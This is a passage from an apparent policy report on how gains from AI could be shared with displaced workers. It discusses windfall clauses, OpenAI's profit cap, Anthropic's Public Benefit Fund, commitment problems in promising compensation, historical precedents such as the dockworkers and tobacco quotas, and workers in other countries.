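The government could also buy AI shares at the market price. Grace would then lose nothing, but the United States already runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year and the debt cost 4 percent, $70 billion a year would be left to share, or about $200 per resident. Taxpayers would owe the interest even if the shares collapsed.

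## Promises by AI companies: windfall clauses and share pledges

An AI company can promise to share its gains before it gets rich and without waiting for Congress, whereas a government has to tax, buy or bargain to get a share. But the promise is worth little if the company can revoke it.

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). A windfall clause is a firm's promise to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that "extremely large" could mean a yearly pre-tax profit of at least 1 percent of world output. They found no firm that had ever earned that much.

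### How a windfall clause works

The clause works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give illustrative brackets. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly its current level, and an AI company makes a profit of $3 trillion in a year.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share given away | Company's profit in this slice | Payment |
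|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.08 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.8 trillion | $360 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | None | None |

The company gives away $370.8 billion, about 12 percent of its profit. That would cover the lost earnings of about 1.5 million people like Daniel, the claims handler, at $250,000 each, but only about an eighth of the annual cost of protecting cognitive workers' income in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

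The brackets depend on world output because a profit of $3 trillion would be much less remarkable in an economy ten times as large. The 1 percent rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. It is meant to get the firm into the habit of paying while little money is at stake. A firm that has made small payments for years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

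The payment depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. If one company earns $5 trillion, it owes about $771 billion. If five companies earn $1 trillion each, none reaches the 20 percent bracket, and together they owe only $44 billion, even though the workers they replaced may have lost just as much.

### Why a company could sign, and why it might

The firm would sign a contract with a separate organisation, the distributor, which would receive and spend the money. Most of the legal difficulty is on the firm's side. Directors of an ordinary American corporation have to act in its best interests. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, let directors give company money to charity if the gifts are reasonable. One guide to what is reasonable is the limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that.

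O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by what it was expected to cost when the firm made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running such a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

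In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that promise costs $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If the firm instead had an even chance of owing that amount every year, starting in five years, the same method would put the cost at about $1.4 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that "the clock is ticking," and the argument that the promise is cheap does get weaker as the windfall gets closer.

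In return, the firm gets goodwill from customers and an advantage in hiring researchers who care about how their work is used. If AI puts millions out of work and makes a few shareholders immensely rich, governments may also tax the firm heavily or seize it, and they might be less tempted to do so if it has already promised to share its profits. The benefits of signing start immediately, but the firm pays only later, if at all.

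The last of these reasons could reduce compensation. If a $371 billion payment persuades a government to drop a tax that would have raised $500 billion, the losers have $129 billion less to share. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, concedes that a tax might be better overall. It defends the clause on the grounds that the clause requires only the consent of individual firms and could pay people in countries that a national tax would not help.

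### When rivals would join

AI companies racing each other might have another reason to sign a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a model where firms compete to build transformative AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety.

A made-up example shows how giving money away can leave a firm better off. Two equally capable firms compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. If only one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 75 percent. But if a firm wins after cutting corners, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each firm 200. A firm can still expect 52.5 from cutting corners against a careful rival, so both are tempted to do it. If both do, each can expect only 25.

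Now suppose both firms have promised to give away 20 if they win. If both are careful, each expects 40 instead of 25. Neither has a reason to cut corners while the other is careful, because doing so would lower its expected payoff to 39. However, a firm that expects its rival to cut corners will still do the same, so the promise works only if the firms trust each other to some extent.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain by joining in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are, although a firm that discovers it is far ahead has an obvious reason to leave. In the example, a firm sure to win without cutting corners would keep 100 by leaving and only 80 by staying. These results are encouraging, but they depend on firms fearing a disaster, so a company confident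 that its own AI is safe has less reason to sign.

### How the money could fail to arrive

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong reason to avoid paying. It could book the profit in a subsidiary that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of everything it owns. Paying the profit to shareholders first would be illegal, because dividends have to come out of what is left after a company's debts. If the company sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would itself count as profit. The paper's replies work less well if the leading researchers resign and start a new company, because there would be no sale to count as profit and the clause would not bind the new company.

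Reinvestment is a bigger problem. Companies deduct research spending and rent for computing power from their profits, so a firm that spends all its revenue on building the next model has no profit to distribute, even if its market value rises by trillions. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the clause on the firm's market value instead, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. A firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, but it could pay in shares.

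Better drafting can't make a windfall clause pay out if competition turns the gains from AI into low prices. In Jackson and Kanik's model, competing AI companies earn no profit, so a windfall clause would pay nothing to the workers they replace, and only a tax could collect any of the gains. Low prices may still do society more good than large donations, but they would not compensate Ana, the translator.

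A firm might also refuse to pay. The distributor could sue if it was independent enough to want to and rich enough to litigate against a company earning 2 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a contract alone probably can't solve this problem.

### Sharing ownership before the windfall

Even a firm that keeps its promise may pay too late. A translator could lose her income years before any company's profits reach 1 percent of world output. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that by the time large-scale redistribution becomes necessary, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid paying for it, and citizens whose work nobody needs may be unable to make them pay.

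They favour predistribution, which means giving people the skills and assets to earn an income before inequality grows, so that less redistribution is needed afterwards. Their model is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, home loans and business loans. For AI, they suggest training, access to computing power and shares in AI companies. For example, a trucking firm that wants approval for driverless lorries could give some of its shares to the drivers it replaces.

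Training is the weaker half of this plan. If AI can soon do most office work, a course in using AI may be useful for only a few years, whereas shares pay their owner whether or not she can find work. Shares are also harder to take away. Alaska's legislature can cut residents' dividend in any year's budget, but if the state had given residents shares instead, the legislature would have to tax or seize those shares.

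The difficulty is that people would need a lot of shares. At a 5 percent return, Daniel would need $300,000 worth to replace the $15,000 a year he lost. Giving every American adult $10,000 in shares today would cost the government $2.7 trillion, and the shares would have to grow thirtyfold in value before the income covered his loss. AI shares might grow that much if AI replaces most workers, but people in financial trouble would probably have sold theirs long before. The government would also have to find the $2.7 trillion before AI had produced most of the gains. So predistribution could give more people a stake in AI and reduce the compensation needed later, but it is unlikely to remove the need for it.

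### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise like this in 2019. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit but needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that investors could buy into. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the cap as a possible variant of their clause. They liked that it directly addressed the problem of a few lucky shareholders getting all the gains, but noted that it would stop some shareholders from receiving further dividends.

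OpenAI weakened the promise before dropping it. In 2023, *The Economist* reported that the cap on investors' returns would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In May 2025, Sam Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many AI companies. Some investors had also made part of their funding conditional on a new corporate structure. In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and its investors got ordinary shares with no limit on their returns.

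In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also got the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

Whether that was a good exchange for the foundation depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the cap would have limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion, and the foundation keeps a 26 percent stake. If the company pays out $500 billion, the foundation gets $130 billion from its stake, whereas the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the foundation gets $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares bring, instead of $9 trillion. The stake is worth more to the foundation up to a payout of about $1.35 trillion. At much larger payouts, when the most people may need compensation,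 the foundation has given up most of the money it would have received under the cap.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also has to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to how it is governed. These conditions deal mainly with control and safety and don't entitle displaced workers to any of the money.

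The foundation said in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). One of its four areas was jobs and the economic effects of AI. The others were life sciences, resilience to AI's risks and community programmes. Even if the whole $1 billion went to people like Daniel, it would compensate only 4,000 of them.

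### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, and the announcement gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem it could address.

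Anthropic has since transferred 846.84 million shares, and the baseline is the public offering price, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026). At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth about $70 billion. If the fund could sell them all at that price, it could compensate about 280,000 people like Daniel. If it instead spent 5 percent a year, it would have about $3.5 billion to spend in the first year.

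The later additions could matter far more, though the board doesn't have to make any. If the share price rose tenfold, the company would be worth about $14 trillion and the original 5 percent would be worth $700 billion. If each step means a 50 percent rise from the last one, the price would have passed five steps, and the board could have raised the stake to 15 percent, worth $2.1 trillion. If each step is instead another 50 percent of the offer price, it would have passed eighteen, and the stake could be 41 percent.

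This design avoids two of the windfall clause's weaknesses. It depends on the share price, so reinvesting profits doesn't reduce what the fund receives, and it starts long before any company earns 1 percent of world output. It also treats shareholders better than a compulsory transfer would. People who bought shares in Anthropic's offering knew about the fund and could account for it in the price they paid, whereas Grace, whose pension lost half its AI shares under Sanders's bill, had no warning.

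The fund's weakness is that it is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity. Anthropic says this makes it easier to switch between different kinds of giving, and that the fund won't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. But until the fund gives something away, the shares have only moved from Anthropic to a company that Anthropic controls. Limited liability companies also have to disclose less than charitable foundations do. According to EconoTimes, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that if the fund makes payments outside conventional charity, it could be harder to judge whether they benefit the public. In October, Anthropic had not yet said who would oversee the fund.

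Anthropic's board ultimately decides whether to add to the fund when the share price rises. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the planned listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial stake in the company, which makes the board somewhat more likely to add to the fund. However, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

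The founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Anthropic says their pledges, employees' pledges and the fund will together direct about 20 percent of the company to public benefit. At the offer price, that stake would be worth about $280 billion, enough to compensate about 1.1 million people like Daniel, although the founders may well prefer other causes.

### Who can take the promise back

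These promises differ more in who can cancel them than in how generous they are.

| Promise | Who can cancel or weaken it |
|---|---|
| Windfall clause, if a firm signs one | The firm and the distributor together. If the firm simply doesn't pay, the distributor has to sue |
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI and its investors, unless an attorney general stopped them. They removed it in 2025 |
| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | OpenAI can't take them back, but the stake shrinks when it issues new shares. The foundation chooses how to spend the money |
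| Anthropic's first 5 percent | Anthropic, which owns the fund, unless it has accepted separate limits |
| Anthropic's further 2 percent steps | Anthropic's board, which can decline each one |
| Anthropic founders' personal pledges | Each founder, until the shares are given away or a contract binds them |
| Shares given directly to individuals | Only a government, by taxing or seizing them |

Anthropic could make its first 5 percent much harder to take back by giving the shares to an independent foundation. But the company would lose some flexibility, and the foundation might spend the money on something other than displaced workers, as OpenAI's foundation mostly plans to do.

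None of the companies' promises gives Ana or Daniel a right to be paid. If a company broke its promise, they would have to hope that a distributor, a board or an attorney general acted for them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting some or all individuals go to court to challenge how a windfall is managed. A company could go further and name the people it will compensate, such as anyone who loses a job in a listed occupation, so that they could sue for the money themselves. The promise would then be worth much more to them, but it would also cost the company much more.

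## Making the promise hold after deployment

Suppose deploying an AI system would give its owners 100 and cost workers 30. The owners promise to pay the workers 40 afterwards, which would leave the owners 60 better off and the workers 10 better off. But once the system is running, the owners already have their 100 and can reconsider whether to pay.

If the workers can still cost the owners 50 by striking or voting for a punitive tax, the owners will keep their promise, because paying leaves them with 60 and refusing leaves them with 50. If AI has reduced the loss workers can impose to 10, refusing leaves the owners with 90. The owners might then pay up to 10 to avoid that loss, so the workers end up at least 20 worse off than if nobody had deployed the system.

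This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the party that made it will later have no reason to keep it. Promising more doesn't help, because the workers can still collect only 10. Workers who see this coming have good reason to resist the deployment. If they stop it, both sides miss a change that could have left everyone better off, and if they can't, the workers lose 20 or more.

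The political Coase theorem holds that if bargaining is costless, people will agree on the efficient policy no matter who holds power, and then divide the gain. *The Political Coase Theorem* tested this in a laboratory. Players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better outcomes for the group, even when using them required political power to change hands.

### Why powerful losers block new technology

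A group strong enough to stop a technology should usually be strong enough to tax it instead. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, explain why some groups block it anyway: the technology may take away their power as well as their income. In their model, a monopolist controls the government and can either block a rival with better technology or let the rival in and tax it. The monopolist blocks the rival if

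(q − s) × T + P − s × R > C

where q is the monopolist's chance of staying in power after blocking the rival and s is the chance after letting the rival in. T is what the monopolist collects from citizens while in power, P is the profit from the old technology, R is the most that a tax on the rival could raise, and C is the cost of blocking.

Suppose T is 50, P is 20, R is 30 and C is 5. If the monopolist is sure to stay in power either way, the left side is −10 and the monopolist lets the rival in, because taxing the rival brings in more than the old business did. If the chance of staying in power is 90 percent after blocking the rival but only 50 percent after letting it in, the left side is 25 and the monopolist blocks the rival, even though the new technology is just as good.

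Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why railways spread so unevenly. In 1850, Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian Empire had 501 and the Habsburg Empire 1,357. Landowners in all these countries stood to lose from industry, since growing cities would raise wages and lower rents. In Britain, they expected the House of Lords to protect them. In Germany, they allied with the industrialists and later won tariffs on farm products. Neither group tried to stop industrialisation, but the Russian and Austrian elites did, because they feared it would bring political change.

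Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and a few countries can't prove much. But the German landowners are a good example of losers whose compensation was secure because they kept their power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, add that elites rarely block change when they face strong political competition or when nobody can dislodge them, and are more likely to block it between these extremes.

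On this theory, translators and claims handlers are like the Luddites, who lost income but had too little political power to stop the machines. AI is then more likely to go ahead without compensation than to be blocked, unless the people who lose income become numerous enough to win elections.

### Why voters reject changes they would later support

A majority can vote against its own interests when people don't know who will gain. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows this with an example of 100 voters. A reform would help the industry where 40 of them work and hurt the industry where the other 60 work. Of those 60, 20 would move to the growing industry and gain, but none of them knows in advance who will. In total, 60 people would gain 0.2 each and 40 would lose 0.2 each.

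Before the vote, nobody in the declining industry knows which 20 of them will gain. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.067. All 60 vote no, although a majority of all voters would gain from the reform and would vote to keep it if somebody imposed it. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms that they later defended.

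Voters can also approve a reform that leaves most of them worse off. Suppose 10 people work in the growing industry and 90 in the declining one, and the reform leaves 30 people 0.3 better off and 70 people 0.067 worse off. The 90 each expect to gain 0.015, so they vote yes, and most of them regret it. They can reverse that decision at the next election, whereas voters who reject a good reform never find out that it would have helped. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore expect a bias towards the status quo. AI may not fit this part of the theory, because firms usually deploy it without asking voters first, and repealing a technology is much harder than restoring a tariff.

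Compensation could win the first vote. The 60 winners gain 12 in total, and paying 0.2 to each of the 40 losers would cost 8. Each winner would pay 0.133 and keep 0.067, so everyone in the declining industry could safely vote yes. But after the reform, the winners are the majority, and each could save 0.133 by voting to stop the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that this possibility limits the use of compensation to win votes.

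### Why governments compensate some losers and not others

A government that does pay may pay the wrong people. *Redistributive Politics and Economic Efficiency* (Dixit and Londregan, 1995) argues that politicians distribute money according to people's political characteristics, which often have little to do with what they have lost. Suppose 50,000 steelworkers live in a few closely contested districts, 50,000 translators are spread across the country, and both groups lose the same amount. A party that promises to help the steelworkers will win more seats than one that promises to help the translators.

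To get workers out of a declining industry, the government has to refuse to top up the pay of those who stay. Politically valuable workers know the government will give in, so they stay. According to Dixit and Londregan, this is one reason governments so often protect declining industries instead of helping people move to better work.

*Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying: Why Governments Pick Losers* offers another explanation, based on the expense of lobbying. If a growing industry wins a subsidy, new firms enter and compete the benefit away. Nobody wants to enter a declining industry, so the firms already there keep whatever they win. This pattern is somewhat encouraging for people who lose from AI, but it works best for groups that are already organised and hard to join. It would help translators less, for example, because anyone can take up translation.

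### Losers who had a veto

Three American groups did get paid, or at least protected, because others couldn't easily go ahead without them.

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had won rules that limited the weight of each load, set the number of men in a gang and required some cargo to be handled twice. In October 1960, their union, the ILWU, and the employers signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (Pacific Maritime Association, 1960), which lifted these restrictions and set up a fund for the workers. The employers agreed to pay in about $29 million over five and a half years. The fund guaranteed registered men pay for 35 hours a week if machines reduced their work, but not if trade fell. It also gave $7,920 to men who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks.

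Machines took away less work than the union had feared, because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. By 1966, the fund had $13 million left, and the union voted to give $1,200 to each of the 10,000 full-time men, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. Much of that $12 million must have gone to people who had lost nothing. The next contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the 35-hour guarantee shortly before the workers were most likely to need it. The Port of Oakland was then investing heavily in container cranes.

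The agreement also limited its benefits to fully registered "A" men, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. This excluded partly registered "B" men, who got work only when there were no "A" men left to send.

The employers had good reason to keep paying, because the ports still needed dockworkers and the union could still strike, as it did for more than four months in 1971 and 1972. In 2002 the union was strong enough to win better pensions in return for accepting new technology. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reports that at least 400 clerks would lose their positions, but the employers would retrain them and guarantee every unionised dockworker a job until retirement.

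Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts kept their veto over full automation instead of selling it. Their union, the ILA, shut the ports for three days in October 2024 to demand a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. It didn't get the ban, but it won protection against fully automated equipment (Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*). The six-year contract, which members ratified in February 2025, also raises top basic pay by 62 percent, from $39 to $63 an hour. Employers can still bring in semi-automated cranes, reportedly only if they add workers.

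For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the raise is worth $48,000 a year by the end of the contract, before adjusting for inflation. But it goes to people who keep their jobs, and it creates no fund for anyone who later loses one. Lorry drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs also depend on the ports, got nothing from it. The ports may also stay less efficient than they could be, which would leave less money for compensation.

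Since the 1930s, federal quotas had limited how much tobacco each farm could sell, which kept the price up. Members of Congress from tobacco states defended the quotas, and ending them without those members' votes would have been difficult. In October 2004, Congress ended the quotas and promised compensation in ten yearly instalments, with quota owners receiving $7 for each pound of quota and growers another $3 a pound. A levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the payments, which totalled about $10 billion.

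A farmer who grew 10,000 pounds under her own quota got $100,000. If she rented the quota, she got $30,000 and the owner got $70,000, even if the owner had stopped farming years before. Hired field hands and workers at the auction warehouses got nothing. The payments depended on quota ownership, which only roughly matched people's losses.

The promise to pay tobacco farmers was unusually hard to break because each recipient had a contract with the government and could sell the future instalments to a bank for cash. Cancelling the payments would have meant defaulting on banks as well as farmers. They continued until 2014, long after the quotas had gone. Trade Adjustment Assistance had no such protection, and Congress let it lapse once trade deals no longer depended on union support.

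### Could AI take away workers' power?

The dockworkers could bargain because the ports couldn't run without them. AI might weaken that kind of power for most workers at once. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the danger to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Governments and companies now invest in people partly because people earn them money. If AI earned the money instead, governments and companies would get much less back from spending on schools, salaries and benefits.

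*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways governments depend on citizens. Citizens pay taxes, apply the law as officials and judges, and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. AI could provide the tax revenue and do much of this work. Surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow, and unions would lose leverage because employers could replace strikers with AI. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less as politicians rely on AI systems for advice and on AI companies for revenue.

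In the opening example, this argument depends on where the workers' power of 50 comes from. If strikes provide 40 of it and votes provide 10, AI that makes strikes useless leaves the workers with 10, and the owners break their promise. If strikes provide 5 and votes provide 45, the workers still have 45, and the owners pay the full 40.

Oil states provide the nearest available evidence. The Intelligence Curse cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat for most of the time since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

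So resource income doesn't always lead a government to neglect its people. But Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt, which supports the view that payment depends on power. A ruler who shares money out of fear can stop once the fear has gone. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, since it could detect threats early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

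### Votes, Norway and fast growth

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this view underestimates democracy. The rich can't credibly promise a poor majority that they will keep paying once the danger of revolution has passed. Giving poor people the vote solves this, because voters then set the taxes, and taking the vote away requires either broad consent or a coup. If AI displaced most workers, the people demanding compensation would also be a majority, unlike the small groups that lost from trade.

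Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. In the original theory, a rentier state lives on money from abroad and needs only a few of its citizens to collect it. A typical Gulf state owns its oil, but AI companies are private, so the government has to tax them, and its revenue still depends on the cooperation of citizens who own AI. Even if one company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could easily tax it heavily or take it over.

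This last argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If a few owners pay most of the taxes, the government has a reason to please those owners, who could threaten to stop production or leave. Goldstein and Salib reply that leaders need a majority to win elections, and a few owners have few votes. But owners can spend money to influence everyone else's votes, a danger Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. A majority also doesn't always get the payment it wants. Alaska's legislature, for example, cut a popular dividend.

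Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall widely for decades. Drago and Laine accept this, and cite research finding that countries already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the political damage others suffered. They doubt that many countries could copy Norway, which had honest officials and working courts long before it found oil. The United States and Britain are much closer to Norway in this respect than to Equatorial Guinea. However, oil never replaced Norwegian workers. It provides about 30 percent of the government's revenue, so the government still needs productive citizens for most of the rest. An economy that ran mainly on AI would test Norwegian institutions much harder.

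Fast growth should also make the promise easier to keep. In Tabarrok's ten-year cases, compensating workers as a group takes a much smaller share of the owners' gain when growth is fast. Fast growth doesn't solve the commitment problem by itself. If the owners in the opening example gained 1,000 instead of 100, and workers could still impose a cost of only 10, selfish owners would still pay no more than 10. But few people are completely selfish, and owners willing to give up 5 percent of their gain would cover the workers' loss of 30 once the gain reached 600.

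Opposition might also arise well before workers lost their power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards disaster without much resistance. People react and organise in response to what they expect as well as to what has happened. In 2023, when AI could do only a small part of their work, Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites research showing that workers who face automation tend to support compensation, though not necessarily spending on things like education.

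Workers might also find new kinds of leverage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people pool their data and bargain over it together, since a large group has more bargaining power than one person. This would help most where AI companies still need new data from people. It would do little for a translator whose published work the companies have already used.

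Both sides could be right about different periods. Votes, courts and strikes still work in the countries where most leading AI companies are based, so people there can demand a binding promise now. It is much less certain that they could do so after AI has replaced most workers, and there is no close precedent. This is a strong reason to make the promise binding early.

### Ways to bind the owners and the government

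A company can refuse to pay, a later government can cancel the payments, or the payments can never start. No single remedy works equally well against all three.

| Remedy | If the owners refuse | If a later government wants to cancel | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Too late to refuse | It would have to take the money back | People already have the money |
| Shares held by individuals | Owners can still try to dilute the shares | It would have to tax or seize them | People already have the shares |
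| Constitutional or trust protection | People can sue, if they have a clear right to payment | It needs more than an ordinary vote | Little help |
| Automatic trigger | Little help without a way to collect | An ordinary vote can repeal it | Payments start by themselves |
| Deployment staged on payment | The next stage doesn't go ahead | It can remove the condition | The next stage waits |

**Payment in advance** removes the owners' temptation to break the promise. Suppose workers lose 30 only if the system works. If the owners pay them 35 before switching it on, the workers will then be at least 5 better off, whatever happens to their bargaining power. But the owners have to pay before the system has earned them anything. They can borrow the money, though they will have lost 35 if the system fails. If the system is equally likely to earn them 100 or nothing, then half the time they would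 be paying for a loss that never happened, as the employers' fund did on the Pacific docks.

Paying in advance also creates a commitment problem, because the workers could take the 35 and then block the system anyway. An independent third party could hold the money and release it when the system starts. A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance exactly who will lose.

**Shares held by individuals** adjust to the size of the gain. If workers own 40 percent of the system, they get 40 when it earns 100 and 400 when it earns 1,000. The other owners can't cancel the workers' dividends while paying their own, but they could cut the workers' stake to 20 percent by issuing themselves enough new shares to double the total. They could also move profits to another company they own. Workers would need strong legal rights as minority shareholders to prevent this. If the shares are meant to last,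 there would also need to be a limit on selling them early.

Wide ownership might also protect the shares politically. Goldstein and Salib note that if ordinary people own more of the AI, the government depends on more people for its revenue. A legislature that wanted to seize the shares would have to take them from millions of owners instead of a few.

Constitutional protection makes payments harder to cancel, but it has to cover the payments themselves. Alaska's constitution protects only the fund. A trust can do something similar for a company's promise. Trustees hold the assets and have a legal duty to the named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries can sue if the trustees don't pay, a right that OpenAI's profit cap didn't give displaced workers.

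The wording matters because a rule that is hard to cancel is also hard to correct. A fixed payment of $10,000 a year is a sixth of a $60,000 salary today, but would be only a twelfth of what the same job would have paid if wages had doubled. A fixed share of national income would keep up better. All these protections depend on courts remaining independent and governments obeying them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could make law too complex for most people to use, a right to sue may be worth less just when people need it.

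A law with an **automatic trigger** could start payments without a new vote when average pay in an occupation falls a certain amount below its earlier trend. A trigger based on total labour income would pay nothing in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, because gains in other occupations offset cognitive workers' losses. Trade Adjustment Assistance had an expiry date, so Congress could end it by doing nothing. Without one, a programme would continue until a majority voted to end it.

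*Position* (2026) makes a related proposal for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. It argues that governments should pass the tax before AI revenue removes their reason to look after citizens. The paper's evidence is less convincing than its proposal. For example, it counts Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the country's record on child health. But passing the tax early is sensible even if the danger is smaller than the paper suggests, because the rate can start near zero and rise only if AI revenue does.

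**Deploying in stages**, with each stage conditional on payment for the last, lets workers keep their veto for longer. Suppose the owners introduce the system in ten stages. Each stage earns them 10 and costs workers 3, and the owners promise to pay workers 4 after each one. If the owners refuse to pay after the first stage, they save 4, but the workers block the other nine stages, which would have earned the owners 54 after payments.

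After the tenth and last stage, the owners lose nothing by refusing to pay the workers. Workers who foresee this will block that stage, which makes the ninth the last, and by the same reasoning they could end up blocking every stage. The owners can prevent this by depositing each payment with a third party before the stage begins, and the third party pays the workers as soon as the stage goes ahead.

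The power to block each stage also can't depend on the labour that the system replaces, or it will shrink with each stage, so a licence would work better than a strike. For example, a state could let driverless lorries onto one group of roads at a time, and only after the operators had deposited the money for the drivers they were about to replace. This would slow the technology down and favour places that don't require payment. The operators would also lobby to remove the condition, and they would have more money to do so after each stage.

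## Reaching people in countries that do not own the AI

Suppose Liza earns $10,000 a year answering calls in Manila for an American insurer. The insurer then replaces her and Daniel, the American claims handler, with an AI system. The US government can tax the insurer and the AI company and use the money to compensate Daniel. It has no obligation to compensate Liza, who can't vote in the US, and the Philippine government can't tax the profits those companies make in America.

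For this to be a Pareto improvement, the winners would have to pay Liza across a border. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) point out that there is no global government to make such payments, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. The commitment problem is also worse for foreign workers, who have even less power to make the owners keep a promise.

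### How a whole country can lose

Even a generous government can't compensate its people if the whole country has become poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz show how this can happen in a model where world output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Automation raises α.

Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 workers. Twenty of the workers live in a country that owns no capital and exports what they make. When capital's share of income, α, is 0.4, world output is 132 and this country earns 15.8. If new machines raise α to 0.5, world output rises to 141, but the country's income falls to 14.1. The rest of the world gains 11.2 and could easily cover the country's loss of 1.7. The country's own government can't fund this compensation by taxing the gains, because nobody inside the country has gained anything.

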